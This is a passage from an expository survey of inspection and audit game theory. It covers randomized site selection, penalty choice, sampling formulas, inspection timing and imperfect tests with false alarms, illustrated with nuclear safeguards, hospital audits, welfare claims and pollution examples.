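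Travel also limits which inspection probabilities are possible. In an example from Kiekintveld and colleagues, a single inspector can choose between two trips, one covering sites 1 and 2 and the other covering sites 2 and 3. She can inspect sites 1 and 3 with a probability of 50% each, but only by inspecting site 2 every time, even if that is unnecessary. ORIGAMI ignores such constraints, so the probabilities it computes may be impossible to achieve. The 2014 algorithm by Blocki and colleagues includes the limits on who may inspect what in the optimization, but it handles far fewer targets.

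The schedule can also reveal information that the site probabilities don't. In the four-site lottery, anyone who sees an inspector arrive at the fourth site knows that nobody will visit the first or the third that day.

### Choosing the punishment as well

So far the inspector has taken the penalty as given, but in *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) she chooses it. The paper's example is a hospital that audits whether employees had good reason to open patients' records. The hospital can audit only one of many record accesses, and it sets a punishment x for anyone it catches. Setting the punishment at x lowers the hospital's payoff by ax even if it punishes nobody, because staff who fear heavy fines work less well. If an audit misses a violation, a journalist or a regulator exposes it later, which harms the hospital more than if the audit had caught it.

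The hospital maximizes its expected payoff at the target that the employee attacks, minus ax, under the same conditions as in a security game. The problem is much harder because the employee's payoff multiplies x by the audit probabilities. If x is fixed, the problem is a linear program again. Blocki and colleagues prove that, apart from some extreme cases, every other target at the optimum is either as attractive to the employee as the attacked one or never audited. This is the equalizing principle again. It reduces the search to a short list of cases, and their algorithm gets as close to the optimum as the user wants in a reasonable time.

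A simpler search, which raises x until the payoff stops improving, can miss a much better x, because the payoff may fall and then rise again. For example, suppose that at any of our three sites the inspector loses 50 from an undetected violation and 10 from a caught one, and that she loses 0.1 for each unit of penalty. She has 0.3 visits, and L starts at 30.

| Penalty L | Inspectee's best gain | Chance of catching him at A | Inspector's loss, with the extra penalty cost |
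|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.21 | 19.5% | 42.2 |
| 40 | 1.19 | 17.6% | 44.0 |
| 52.4 | 0 (he complies) | – | 2.2 |

Raising L from 30 to 40 makes her worse off. The heavier penalty does not deter him, but it makes A less attractive, so she has to move visits to the other sites to keep him from preferring them. He gives up altogether only when L reaches about 52, so the lack of benefit at 40 does not rule out a larger increase.

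The 2014 paper also lets the punishment differ between targets, and finds that the best punishment at the target attacked is always zero. This follows from the assumption that an attack will happen somewhere. The defender wants it to happen where she is watching most closely, and punishing it there would drive the attacker to another target. Results from models that leave out compliance may therefore mislead an inspector who hopes for compliance.

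### Sampling items within a site

A site may contain thousands of items, such as containers of nuclear material or pages of records, and an inspector who gets inside usually has time to examine only some of them. Suppose there are N items, the inspectee has tampered with r of them, and the inspector draws n at random and recognizes every defect she looks at. In attribute sampling of this kind, one defective item in the sample is enough to expose the violation. The detection probability is

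D = 1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the hypergeometric formula. With ten items, two of them defective, and a sample of three, she misses both with probability 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47%, so D is 53%.

For small samples from large stocks, a simpler formula comes close:

D ≈ 1 − (1 − r/N)^n.

The approximation treats each draw as if the inspector had put the previous item back, so it slightly understates the detection probability D. With 1,000 items, ten defects and a sample of 100, the exact value of D is 65.3%, and the approximation gives 63.4%. To reach 90%, she needs to sample 205 items by the exact formula and 230 by the approximation.

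The approximation depends on the share of defects, not on the size of the stock. If 1% of the items are defective, an inspector who samples 230 finds at least one defect about 90% of the time, whether there are 1,000 items or a million. But the inspectee usually needs a certain number of defects, not a certain share, so a small violation is easier to hide in a large stock. If he needs only ten defects in a stock of 100,000, an inspector who samples 230 items finds one only 2.3% of the time, and would have to examine about a fifth of the stock to raise that to 90%.

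The inspectee also chooses how large to make each defect. Suppose he wants to divert ten containers' worth of material from a stock of 1,000 full containers. If the inspector's test detects any shortfall, he should empty ten containers completely, since spreading the theft over more of them only gives her more chances to find it. But quick tests often detect only large shortfalls. Suppose a quick check takes one hour and detects a shortfall only if more than 40% of a container's contents are missing, while a precise measurement takes ten hours and detects any shortfall. He can then evade all quick checks by taking 40% from each of 25 containers. If the inspector has 400 hours, her options include the following.

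| Inspector's plan | D if he empties 10 containers | D if he takes 40% from 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 quick checks | 99% | 0% |
| 40 precise measurements | 34% | 64% |
| 50 quick checks and 35 precise measurements | 59% | 59% |

The mixed plan is the best of the three, because the inspectee will choose whichever way of stealing is safer. She has applied the equalizing principle to his methods instead of his sites. Moving even a few hours from one test to the other would make one of the methods safer for him. If she reported only the 99% from her quick checks, the figure would be correct, but it would apply to a method he has no reason to choose.

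### One evader or many

The equalizing principle assumes a single evader who compares all the sites. Suppose instead that A, B and C belong to three independent firms, each of which violates if it would gain from violating at its own site. The table compares three ways of using 0.3 visits.

| Visits (A, B, C) | Best gain of one evader who controls all three | Independent firms that comply |
|---|---|---|
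| 0.195, 0.105, 0 | 2.21 | none |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 6 | one (C) |
| 0.07, 0.167, 0.063 | 7.2 | two (B and C) |

The best plan against one evader is the worst against three independent firms, because it leaves every site below its deterrence threshold and all three firms violate. Against independent firms, visits deter a violation only if they bring the site up to its threshold, so the inspector should choose the sites where deterrence prevents the most harm. If a violation at A did more damage than violations at B and C together, she would assign 0.25 visits to A and accept violations at the other two.

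A small budget can therefore deter more violations if the inspector concentrates it openly. Suppose a road has ten stretches and one police patrol, and drivers slow down only if the chance of meeting the patrol is at least 25%. If the patrol picks any of the ten stretches at random, the chance is 10% on each, and everyone speeds. If the police announce that the patrol will be on one of four named stretches, with equal odds, drivers slow down on those four but still speed on the other six. With three patrols, the announcement would be a mistake, because a random choice among all ten stretches would give a 30% chance on each and slow traffic on the entire road.

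Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used speeding drivers as a metaphor for school examinations. He concluded that incentives should be concentrated for people who find the desired action difficult. For pupils who struggle to learn, this means announcing exactly what the test will require. In the terms used here, these people have a high deterrence threshold, so a small, uncertain chance of a check does not deter them.

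The police can also concentrate their effort in time. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, show that intermittent periods of intense surveillance can be the best policy for police with a variety of aims. An earlier version, *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (2005), reached this result for police whose only aim is to minimize the crime rate, and considered variants for speeding, drugs and screening against terrorism. The crackdowns are arbitrary in that the days or places singled out need not differ from the others. Drivers have to know when a crackdown is on, because otherwise they respond to the average rate of surveillance and the police lose the benefit.

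Whether crackdowns are worthwhile depends on how much drivers differ. Suppose the average inspection probability is 10% and every driver slows down only when the probability reaches 25%. Inspecting at 25% on 40% of days then produces 40% compliance, while a steady 10% produces none. If half the drivers instead slow down at 10% and the other half need 25%, the steady rate produces 50% compliance and the crackdown still produces 40%. If the budget then falls to an average of 5%, a steady rate produces no compliance and crackdowns are better again, but at a lower rate than before. Inspecting at 10% on half the days yields 25% compliance, compared with 20% for inspecting at 25% on a fifth of them. In general, concentrating inspections is better where compliance rises more than proportionally with inspections. To find out where that is, an inspector has to know or test how people respond.

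Concentrating inspections on some sites doesn't help against an adversary who needs only one uninspected site. A smuggler with a single important cargo who knows which four stretches are patrolled would use one of the other six. A treaty inspector who faces one government should therefore equalize, even if the sites nominally belong to different companies, because the government can direct the violation to any of them. A regulator who faces many unconnected firms has good reason to concentrate inspections, as long as the firms don't collude or move their violations to the sites she doesn't inspect.

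### When evaders crowd together

With many evaders, the chance of an audit can depend on how many people cheat. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study an agency that pays people according to what they report about themselves and audits some of the reports. One example is Supplemental Security Income, an American welfare programme open only to people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. In the model, the agency commits to an audit policy, and the applicants then settle into whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency.

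To see why the worst equilibrium matters, take the payments and penalty from one of their examples. A low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2, and an audited liar pays a penalty of 4. If the audit probability is p, a false high claim is worth 2 − 4p on average, which exceeds the honest payment of 1 when p is below 25%. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants are entitled to the high payment, and the agency audits 20 of the high claims. If only the 50 entitled applicants claim the high payment, the audit probability is 40% and lying is worth 0.4. If all 100 claim it, the probability falls to 20% and lying is worth 1.2. Both outcomes are stable because no applicant gains by being the only one to change their claim.

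Thirteen audits are enough to stop already honest applicants from lying, but ruling out the bad equilibrium takes more than 25. Das and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Below a certain budget, everyone making the highest claim is an equilibrium under any audit policy, and the agency does best to spend all its audits on that claim. Above that budget, the agency can remove the bad equilibrium by adjusting its audits to the claims it receives, with the threat of concentrating on the highest claim as soon as too many people make it.

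Indifferent applicants here do what is worst for the agency, the reverse of Maschler's assumption. In the same example, with a cost of 1 per audit, the agency's payoff per applicant is 0.25 if it audits exactly 25% of high claims and close to 1.88 if it audits slightly more. No optimum exists, so the algorithm returns a policy slightly above the threshold, as Maschler advised.

In simulations with three kinds of applicant, Das and colleagues find that when most applicants are entitled to the highest payment, the agency does better to let everyone claim it than to pay for the audits that would keep the rest honest. They also confirm that heavier penalties never hurt an agency that can commit itself, although their agency, unlike the hospital, can threaten severe penalties at no cost.

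### Targeting by risk

Uniform sampling is the right plan when the sites are equally tempting or when the inspector cannot tell which are more tempting. In an example of equal temptation from Das and colleagues, every claim above a cut-off earns the same payment and carries the same penalty, so the agency minimizes the incentive to lie by auditing all of those claims at the same rate. Uniform sampling wastes visits when the sites differ and the inspector knows how. With 0.3 visits for our three sites, it left a single evader a gain of 6, compared with 2.21 under the equalized plan.

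A rule that sets the same minimum for every site can do the same damage. Here, a minimum of 10% per site would use up the whole budget and force the inspector into the even split. *Detection probabilities in fuel cycle oriented safeguards*, a conference paper on nuclear inspections, treats the spreading of inspections over a country's fuel cycle as a zero-sum game over the detection probability. It argues against setting minimum detection probabilities without regard to the country's fuel cycle. One possible reason is that a single standard would be too lax for a country with few plants or out of reach for a country with many. In the site model, one visit a month gives a detection probability of 50% in a country with two equally attractive plants, but only 5% in a country with 20.

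The inspector should set her probabilities according to how much each site would tempt the evader if she did not inspect it, and what he would lose if she caught him there. Both can be high at a site with no recorded violations. Inspectorates often measure risk by past violations, which is sensible for boilers because their failures are not planned. Past violations are a less reliable guide to an evader, because the record partly reflects where earlier inspections were weak and where inspectors happened to look. He can also move to other sites if the inspector shifts her visits to those with violations last year.

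For the same reason, a low-risk site can rarely go without inspections. If the inspector has the 0.48 visits needed for full deterrence but never visits C, the inspectee violates there and gains 2, however often she visits A and B. With 0.3 visits she was right to leave C alone, but only because he could already gain more than 2 elsewhere. Neglected sites matter more as inspections improve at the others, and an inspector who wants full deterrence has to visit every site where the inspectee would gain from a violation.

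The inspector may also have misjudged the gains. Suppose a violation at C is actually worth 5. Under the plan that ignores C, the inspectee violates there and gains 5. If she had moved 0.05 visits to C, he would gain 3.25 there and 3.16 at A or B. But if her original estimate was correct, moving those visits raises his gain from 2.21 to 3.16. I think most inspectors should accept this, since they know the gains only roughly and the inspectee knows them well.

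Inspectees can also manipulate low-risk ratings. An inspectee who learns what earns a site a low rating can keep one site exemplary until the visits stop, then commit the violation there. Occasional random visits make this less attractive. They also produce the only data that can show the inspector her ratings are wrong, because a site nobody visits keeps its clean record whatever happens there.

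## Theory: when to inspect

An inspectee who faces repeated inspections may learn that the inspector has just left, or how many visits she has remaining, and time his violation accordingly. The inspector's best timing depends on whether he can see her visits and whether a later visit can still uncover an earlier violation. As before, we assume that her tests produce no misses and no false alarms.

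### Counting the visits

In Dresher's game, the inspector has m visits to spread over n periods. The inspectee can count the visits, and a violation leaves no trace. If she catches him, the game ends. The game is zero-sum, and the inspectee gets 0 for complying, 1 for a successful violation and −b for a failed one, where the penalty factor b is L/g in the terms of the one-site game.

Suppose she has one visit for four periods, he intends one violation, and b is 1. We solve the game backwards, starting with two periods left and the visit unused. Suppose he waits. If she visits now, he can violate safely in the last period and gain 1. If she doesn't, she will certainly visit in the last period, so he will comply and get 0. Waiting is worth p to him, where p is the probability that she visits now. Violating now is worth (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. The two are equal when p is 1/3, and the game is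 then worth 1/3 to him.

With three periods left, waiting is worth 1 to him if she visits now and 1/3 if she doesn't, which averages p + (1 − p)/3. Violating now is still worth 1 − 2p. The two are equal when p is 1/4, which makes the game worth 1/2 to him. With all four periods left, the same calculation gives p = 1/5 and a value of 3/5 to him, or −3/5 to the inspector. As long as she hasn't used her visit, she therefore inspects with probability 1/5 in the first period, 1/4 in the second, 1/3 in the third and 1 in the last.

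Overall, these probabilities give the visit a 20% chance of falling in each of the first three periods and a 40% chance of falling in the last. The inspectee could also wait until he has seen the visit and then violate. That succeeds unless the visit comes in the last period, so it too has a 60% chance of success. The last period gets extra weight because only a visit then leaves him no safe period afterwards.

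Von Stengel solved the game for any number of periods and visits. The inspector visits in the current period with probability

p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m),

where s(n, m) = C(n, 0)b^m + C(n, 1)b^(m−1) + … + C(n, m),

and C(n, i) is again the number of ways to choose i items from n. With one visit, s(n, 1) is n + b and s(n − 1, 0) is 1, so p is 1/(n + b). If the inspectee intends a single violation, the game is worth −C(n − 1, m)/s(n, m) to the inspector. For four periods and one visit, this is −3/(4 + b). Raising b from 1 to 4 lowers the first inspection probability from 1/5 to 1/8 and improves her value from −3/5 to −3/8. She can now save the visit for the last period five times out of eight, because the heavier penalty makes him more reluctant to violate early.

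The next table extends the four-period example to more visits.

| Visits | First-period inspection probability, b = 1 | Worth to inspectee, b = 1 | First-period inspection probability, b = 4 | Worth to inspectee, b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.60 | 12.5% | 0.375 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.27 | 18% | 0.079 |
| 3 | 47% | 0.07 | 20% | 0.006 |

As the number of visits grows, the probability of inspecting in the first period approaches the deterrence threshold of the one-period game, which is 50% for b = 1 and 20% for b = 4. With a single visit, the probability stays well below that threshold, and the inspectee holds back partly because he hopes to violate safely once he has seen the visit happen.

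No penalty is heavy enough to remove that hope, because 3/(4 + b) is always above zero. If he could not see the visit, a random choice among the four periods would give her a 25% chance of catching him in any of them. With b = 4, that exceeds the 20% threshold, so he would comply. Being able to watch the inspector is therefore worth 0.375 to him here.

An inspector who can't hide her visits can commit to a separate random draw in each of four periods, with a 25% chance of a visit each time. She still makes one visit on average, but the evader can't use past visits to predict later ones, and with b = 4 he complies throughout. Her workload is uneven, though. Over the four periods, she makes no visits 32% of the time and at least two 26% of the time. A budget that fixes the average number of visits therefore deters better than a quota of the same size, if the inspectorate can cope with the busy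 years.

### Violations the inspector has missed

In the backward calculation, the inspector knows what has already happened. In practice, she doesn't know whether the inspectee violated in a period when she didn't inspect. If he intends only one violation, not knowing does her no harm, because once he has violated, nothing she does can change the result. She should therefore act as if the violation were still to come.

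With several intended violations this argument no longer works, because the inspector's later visits matter whether or not the first violation succeeded. Yet p in von Stengel's formula depends only on the periods left, the visits left and b, not on how many violations the inspectee intends. In the four-period example with b = 1 and a reward of 1 for each success, the inspector's expected loss is 0.6 if he intends one violation, 1 if he intends two and 1.2 if he intends three. In all three cases she starts with an inspection probability of 1/5 and raises it in the same steps.

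Von Stengel proves that the result holds if and only if the penalty for each attempt is the same multiple b of the reward at stake. The rewards may differ from one violation to the next, as when a state steals nuclear material in several batches and the last batch completes a bomb. If every failed attempt instead carried the same penalty, the inspector would want to inspect more often when the valuable last batch was due, but she could not know when that was. Von Stengel admits he has no intuitive explanation for the result beyond the algebra.

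Ending the game when the inspector catches a violation suits arms control, where exposure usually transforms the situation, better than it suits routine offences. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis describe a firm with truckloads of toxic waste. Each day it can dump one load in the river, which costs it 1 if the inspector is watching, or dispose of the load legally at a cost of q, a number between 0 and 1. The game continues after the firm is caught. If the firm has at least one load for every day and there are more days than visits left, the inspector should watch with probability q each day, regardless of the exact number of days and visits remaining.

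This is because dumping today leaves tomorrow's situation unchanged, so the firm compares a certain cost of q with an expected cost of p, and is indifferent when they are equal. With 20 days, one visit and q = 1/2, the inspector visits on the first day half the time. In Dresher's game with 20 periods, one visit and b = 1, she would do so less than 5% of the time. An early visit hurts her much more there, because the inspectee can then safely carry out his one violation.

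### Leadership over several periods

Commitment again changes only the inspectee's response, not the inspection probabilities. In von Stengel's version for several periods, the inspectee complies as long as the inspector has visits left, then violates in every remaining period until he has carried out all the violations he intended.

In the four-period example with b = 1, suppose that a caught violation also harms the inspector, say a fifth as much as an undetected one. Commitment then lowers her expected loss from 3/(4 − 0.2), or 0.79, to 0.6, because she never bears the loss from a caught violation. The inspectee gets 0.6 either way.

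Commitment therefore achieves less here than in the one-period game, where it ended violations altogether. The inspectee still violates whenever the visit comes in one of the first three periods, which happens 60% of the time. These violations all come after the last visit, so to prevent them the inspector needs either a visit in reserve for every remaining period or a lottery that never runs out.

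### Violations that last

In Dresher's game, an inspector who visits in March cannot learn whether a violation took place in February. But many violations leave lasting evidence. If nuclear material is missing, for example, an inspector who arrives late will still discover the loss. Her problem is then how long the violation goes undetected.

In the games that Avenhaus and Krieger call "playing for time", the inspector makes thorough checks at the beginning and end of the year, when she detects any violation under way. She also makes a fixed number of less intrusive visits in between. The inspectee times the start of one violation so that it lasts as long as possible before she detects it at her next visit.

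Diamond solved this game in 1982 for visits that the inspectee cannot observe, such as checks by remote instruments. We consider one visit in a year and measure time in years. Each side wants to act early, but after the other. A visit just after the violation starts ends it at once, but a violation that starts just after the visit lasts until the end of the year. A fixed date is therefore a mistake for the inspector if some way of choosing the date at random does better. We can find the right probabilities by making the inspectee indifferent about when to start.

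Let f(s) be the probability density of a visit at time s, so that the chance of a visit in a very short interval ds is f(s)ds. Suppose the inspectee is about to start at time s and considers waiting for ds:

- If no visit falls in the interval, waiting shortens his violation by ds.
- If the visit does fall in the interval, waiting lets him avoid it, and his violation lasts for the rest of the year, which is 1 − s.

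The gain and the loss balance when f(s)(1 − s) = 1, so f(s) = 1/(1 − s). The chance of a visit by time t is then −ln(1 − t), which reaches 100% at t = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632 of a year (7.6 months). The inspector always visits within the first 7.6 months, with a probability density that rises over that period.

If the inspectee starts at the end of that period, he knows the visit is over and has 1/e of a year, or 4.4 months, until the year-end check. He is indifferent among all earlier starting times, so each of them also gives him an expected 4.4 months before detection. Starting later gives him less time because the year-end check is closer. The inspector makes no late visit because it would find a violation only a little sooner than that check would.

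The inspectee has to randomize too, or she could time her visit to his starting date. He makes her indifferent in the same way if the probability that he has started by time t is (1/e)/(1 − t). He therefore starts on the first day of the year with 37% probability, and otherwise at a random time in the next 7.6 months.

### Random or evenly spaced visits

The inspector could instead visit at regular intervals. A single visit after six months limits every violation to six months, so Diamond's lottery shortens the expected time by 1.6 months. The table compares the two plans for more visits. It uses 1/(k + 1) of a year for k regular visits and, for the lottery, Diamond's approximation for large k, which is 1/(2k + 2/3) of a year.

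| Visits between the yearly checks | Random and unobserved: expected months to detection | Evenly spaced: longest possible time in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

With many visits, randomizing their timing cuts the time a violation goes undetected almost in half, about as much as doubling the number of regular visits would. Under a regular schedule, the inspectee starts the violation just after a visit and goes undetected until the next one. If he can't predict the visits, he goes undetected for about half an interval on average.

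This advantage depends on secrecy. In Diamond's solution, a single random number fixes all the dates for the year. With two visits, the first falls in the first five months and the second between 5.0 and 9.4 months. For example, a draw in the middle of the range puts them at 2.6 and 7.8 months. An inspectee who knew the method could calculate the second date from the first. If he started a violation just after the first visit, he would have 5.2 months until the second, compared with four months under a regular schedule.

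Because inspectors arriving at the gate are hard to miss, the Avenhaus–Krieger model lets the inspectee see each visit and then decide whether to start a violation. The inspector still fixes her dates at the beginning of the year. With one visit at time t, measured in years, the inspectee can start at once and go undetected for t, or wait for the visit and go undetected for 1 − t. The inspector minimizes the larger of these by visiting at mid-year. With perfect tests and k visits, the best dates divide the year into k + 1 equal parts, and she loses nothing by announcing them.

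She gains nothing by randomizing either. Suppose she chose the date of her one visit at random between three and nine months, so that it came after six months on average. The inspectee could expect six months whether he started at once or waited until after the visit. Only the average date affects his expected time, so randomizing around the regular date neither helps nor hurts her.

In the Avenhaus–Canty model, the inspector also decides as she goes along, choosing each date only after the previous visit. Avenhaus and Krieger report that regular spacing remains optimal with perfect tests. This is convenient, since planning during the year would cause inspectorates considerable organizational problems, according to Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*. (Tests that can miss a violation shift the best dates.)

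These results differ from the train inspector's experience, where a fixed plan fails because a passenger without a ticket has gone by the next check. Stolen material is still missing at the next check, so even a known inspection date limits how long the theft can go unnoticed.

Detection can also take longer than the expected time. Nuclear inspectors often work with a critical time, based on how long a state would need to turn stolen material into a weapon. In 2010, Avenhaus and Krieger used three months as an example and found that one random visit a year is not enough, because the expected time to detection is 4.4 months if the inspector can come on any day and 5.5 months if she can come only at the end of a quarter.

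Two random visits on any day would cut the average detection time to 2.6 months. But a violation starting on the first day would go undetected for more than three months 42% of the time. With three regular visits, every violation would be detected within three months, even if the inspectee knew all the dates. When late detection is as bad as none, the inspector should plan for the longest detection time rather than the average.

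### Monitoring without an end date

Most inspection regimes have no final period and aim to deter violations. Avenhaus and Krieger's condition for deterrence in the yearly game also applies to them. If a violation brings a steady gain until an inspection ends it and a fixed penalty follows, the inspectee complies when the expected gain before detection is smaller than the penalty. This must hold at every moment, because the inspectee can start a violation at any time.

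Suppose a violation gains him 1 per month and costs him 12 when the inspector finds it. She then has to make sure that the expected wait for the next visit never exceeds 12 months. Three schedules do this, and each needs one visit a year on average:

- **Fixed dates.** She visits every 12 months. The wait is longest just after a visit.
- **Constant hazard.** The chance of a visit is the same at every moment, however long ago the last one was. With a rate of 1/12 per month, the expected wait is always 12 months, and the inspectee learns nothing from watching.
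- **Minimum gap.** She never visits in the first three months after a visit. At the end of the gap she visits with a probability of 25%, and otherwise switches to the constant hazard. The expected wait just after a visit is 3 + 0.75 × 12, which is again 12 months.

Without the 25% chance at the end of the gap, the expected wait just after a visit would be 15 months, and the inspectee would violate.

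The schedules are no longer equivalent if we change the assumptions. For example, the agreement may lapse, ending both the gain and the penalty, or the violation may be over in a month and leave no trace. The table shows the longest average time between visits that still deters violations.

| Schedule | Violation lasts until found | The same, with a 5% monthly chance that the agreement lapses | Violation lasts one month and leaves no trace |
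|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | 12 months | 9.4 months | 1 month |
| Three-month gap | 12 months | 11.8 months | does not deter |
| Constant hazard | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |

Fixed inspection dates weaken deterrence just after each visit, because a penalty a year away counts for less if the agreement may lapse before then. Just before a visit, deterrence is stronger than it needs to be, and the inspector cannot shift the excess to the period when it is too weak. A constant hazard, meaning the same chance of inspection at every moment, avoids this excess. In any short interval, the inspectee gains 1 per month from violating and risks a penalty of 12 at a rate of 1/12 per month, which is an expected loss of 1 per month. The gain and the expected loss are therefore equal however long the violation or the agreement lasts.

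Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, study a similar trade-off in a model of a firm that cares about its reputation. The firm must keep making an effort to maintain quality, which changes only occasionally, and an inspection reveals the current quality to everyone. The regulator commits to a timing rule that keeps the firm working. A distant inspection gives the firm little incentive, because the firm discounts the future and quality may have changed again by then. If the regulator cares only about the firm's effort and the cost of inspections, the best rule is to inspect at a constant hazard rate.

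The regulator in their model may also want to know the quality for its own sake, for example to warn consumers. She then learns little from a visit soon after the last one, since quality has probably not changed, and a long interval leaves her badly informed. Both are common under a constant hazard. If visits average one a year, the chance of a second visit within a month of the first is 8%, and the chance of no visit for two years is 14%. Fixed dates avoid both extremes, and Varas and colleagues find that they tend to be best when the firm has little temptation to shirk. When the temptation is stronger, the best rule can combine fixed timing with a constant hazard. Each visit is followed by a gap, a possible visit at the end of the gap, and a constant hazard from then on.

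In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle (2023) leave out the value of information and still find that fixed dates are sometimes best. A principal hires an agent for a long project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. She inspects at a cost and fires him if she finds that he has shirked. She should inspect at regular intervals if his work mainly brings the breakthrough closer, and at random if it mainly prevents a breakdown. The agent's behaviour affects how likely the project is to end before the next inspection, and therefore whether he prefers a known inspection date or a random one.

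Neither model describes a treaty exactly. Ball and Knoepfle's second case is probably closer, since a treaty usually requires a state to prevent or refrain from something. But their agent stands to lose his job, while a state that violates a treaty may expect to lose much less.

A constant hazard is the safest choice for an inspector who mainly wants to deter violations and doesn't know how long one would last or how much the inspectee discounts a distant penalty. She should keep a minimum gap between inspections only if no worthwhile violation fits into it, for instance because preparing one takes longer than the gap. Fixed dates are suitable when violations leave lasting traces and she has to limit how long they can go undetected. They also let both sides prepare, which can make a thorough check cheaper.

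An inspector who faces both lasting and short violations can combine fixed and random inspections. A full inventory on a fixed date each year would find missing material within 12 months, even if no random visit took place that year. Random visits between inventories could catch short violations. These visits could be quick because the inspector would not have to establish whether anything had gone missing since the last inventory.

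## Theory: imperfect tests and the cost of false alarms

In the models so far, a visit has nearly always exposed a violation and has never led to a false accusation. Real tests miss some violations and raise some false alarms. Rothenstein and Zamir describe a plant whose manager saves money by letting sewage run into the water supply. An inspector checks the water once per period, but her results also depend on measurement errors and conditions such as temperature and season.

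Suppose her instrument shows one of four readings, with the following probabilities.

| Reading | If the plant complies | If the plant pollutes | Second column divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | 80% | 16 |
| Raised | 25% | 15% | 0.6 |
| Slightly raised | 30% | 4% | 0.13 |
| Normal | 40% | 1% | 0.025 |

The inspector has to decide which readings raise an alarm. If only a high reading does, the false alarm probability α is 5% and the miss probability β is 20%. If a raised reading also counts, α rises to 30% and β falls to 5%. If everything except a normal reading counts, α is 60% and β is 1%.

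### The best test for a given false alarm probability

*Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) solves this kind of game in two steps. The first step holds α fixed. An inspectee who has decided to violate wants β as high as possible and the inspector wants it as low as possible, so this step is a zero-sum game over β that doesn't depend on fines or gains. The second step uses the payoffs to determine α and the probability of a violation. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013), the 2002 survey by Avenhaus and colleagues divides the problem the same way.

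The first step uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics. The inspector ranks the possible readings by the ratio in the last column of the table and adds them to the alarm list from the top until the false alarm probability reaches α. This order is best because the ratio measures how many violators an alarm at each reading catches per unit of false alarm probability. With α at 5%, an alarm at every high reading catches 80% of polluters. If she instead used the 5% on a randomly chosen fifth of the raised readings, she would catch 3%.

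The lemma assumes a single, known way of violating. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, point out that an inspectee who can violate in several ways will choose one with the inspector's test in mind. The inspector therefore has to find a test and a violation such that the test is the best one against that violation and no other violation is harder for that test to detect. If such a pair exists, she can still use the lemma.

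Nuclear material accounting is the best-known case. The opening stock plus deliveries minus shipments should equal the closing stock, and any difference is called "material unaccounted for". Measurement errors make this difference vary even when nothing has been stolen. Suppose these errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 kg over a year, and a thief needs 2.5 kg. If the inspector raises an alarm when more than 1.64 kg is unaccounted for, the probability of a false alarm (α) is 5% and the probability of missing the theft (β) is 20%. Reducing α to 1% raises β to 43%.

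Suppose she also takes stock at mid-year. She then has two balances, and the thief can take everything in one half of the year or divide the theft. We assume the errors in the two balances are independent and equally large, and we keep α at 5% for the whole year. If she tests each balance separately, she catches a theft confined to one half 94% of the time but an evenly divided one only 67% of the time, so he divides it. If she adds the balances and tests the total, she catches him 80% of the time however he divides the theft.

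Avenhaus proved in 1986 that testing the total is best whenever the errors are normally distributed, even if they are correlated. The mid-year stocktaking then contributes nothing to the test. This result assumes that early detection has no extra value and that the thief cannot change his plan. Avenhaus and Zamir also study a two-period game without these assumptions. Both sides see the first balance, and the thief gives up if it looks too suspicious. If the first balance was high, the inspector needs less evidence to raise an alarm in the second period. Avenhaus and Zamir could solve the equations for this game only numerically.

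### How many false alarms to accept

A false alarm costs a compliant inspectee F, for example because production stops during the investigation. Avenhaus and Zamir assume that the investigation always establishes the truth, and that F is smaller than L, the loss from a detected violation. If the inspector tests with probability p, the inspectee can expect

- −pαF if he complies, and
- g − p(1 − β)(g + L) if he violates.

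Complying is at least as good as violating when

p ≥ g / [(1 − β)(g + L) − αF].

Misses make violating less risky, and false alarms make complying less attractive, so both raise the required inspection probability. Without false alarms, the formula reduces to g/[(1 − β)(g + L)], the equilibrium inspection rate that Kolokoltsov and colleagues give for this case. The next table uses g = 10, L = 30 and F = 20.

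| Alarm at | α | β | Required inspection probability | False alarms per period at a compliant plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| High readings | 5% | 20% | 32% | 1.6% |
| High or raised readings | 30% | 5% | 31% | 9.4% |
| All but normal readings | 60% | 1% | 36% | 21.7% |

A more sensitive test can deter less if it also accuses more managers who comply, because a manager who expects an accusation either way has less to lose by polluting. The most sensitive setting catches 99% of the polluters it tests, but it requires more inspections to deter pollution than the setting that catches 80%.

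Adding a reading to the alarm list helps deterrence if its ratio in the first table is above F/(g + L), which is 0.5 here. A raised reading has a ratio of 0.6, so it qualifies even though compliant plants produce it more often than polluting ones. The threshold is below 1 because a false alarm leaves an honest manager 20 worse off, while detection leaves a polluter 40 worse off than escaping. If F were 30, the threshold would be 0.75, and only high readings should trigger an alarm.

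In practice the inspector would probably prefer to act only on high readings, even with F at 20. Acting on raised readings as well saves her one visit per hundred periods but multiplies the false alarms by almost six. If a visit costs 1, she loses more than she saves when a false alarm costs more than 0.13, as most investigations do.

She could also do without a test and investigate plants at random. In the formula, this means raising an alarm at every visit, so α is 100% and β is zero. She would have to investigate half the plants in each period, and each investigation of an honest plant would cost that plant 20.

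Avenhaus and Okada let the inspector test every time and announce her test in advance. She then needs to satisfy

L = (g + L)β + αF,

which is the deterrence condition with p at 100%. In the example, she can do so by acting on 32% of the high readings, drawn by lot, which gives an α of 1.6%. For the manager, this is the same as a test in 32% of periods with action on every high reading. An inspector with cheap tests and expensive investigations can therefore test everything and hold the lottery over the alarms.

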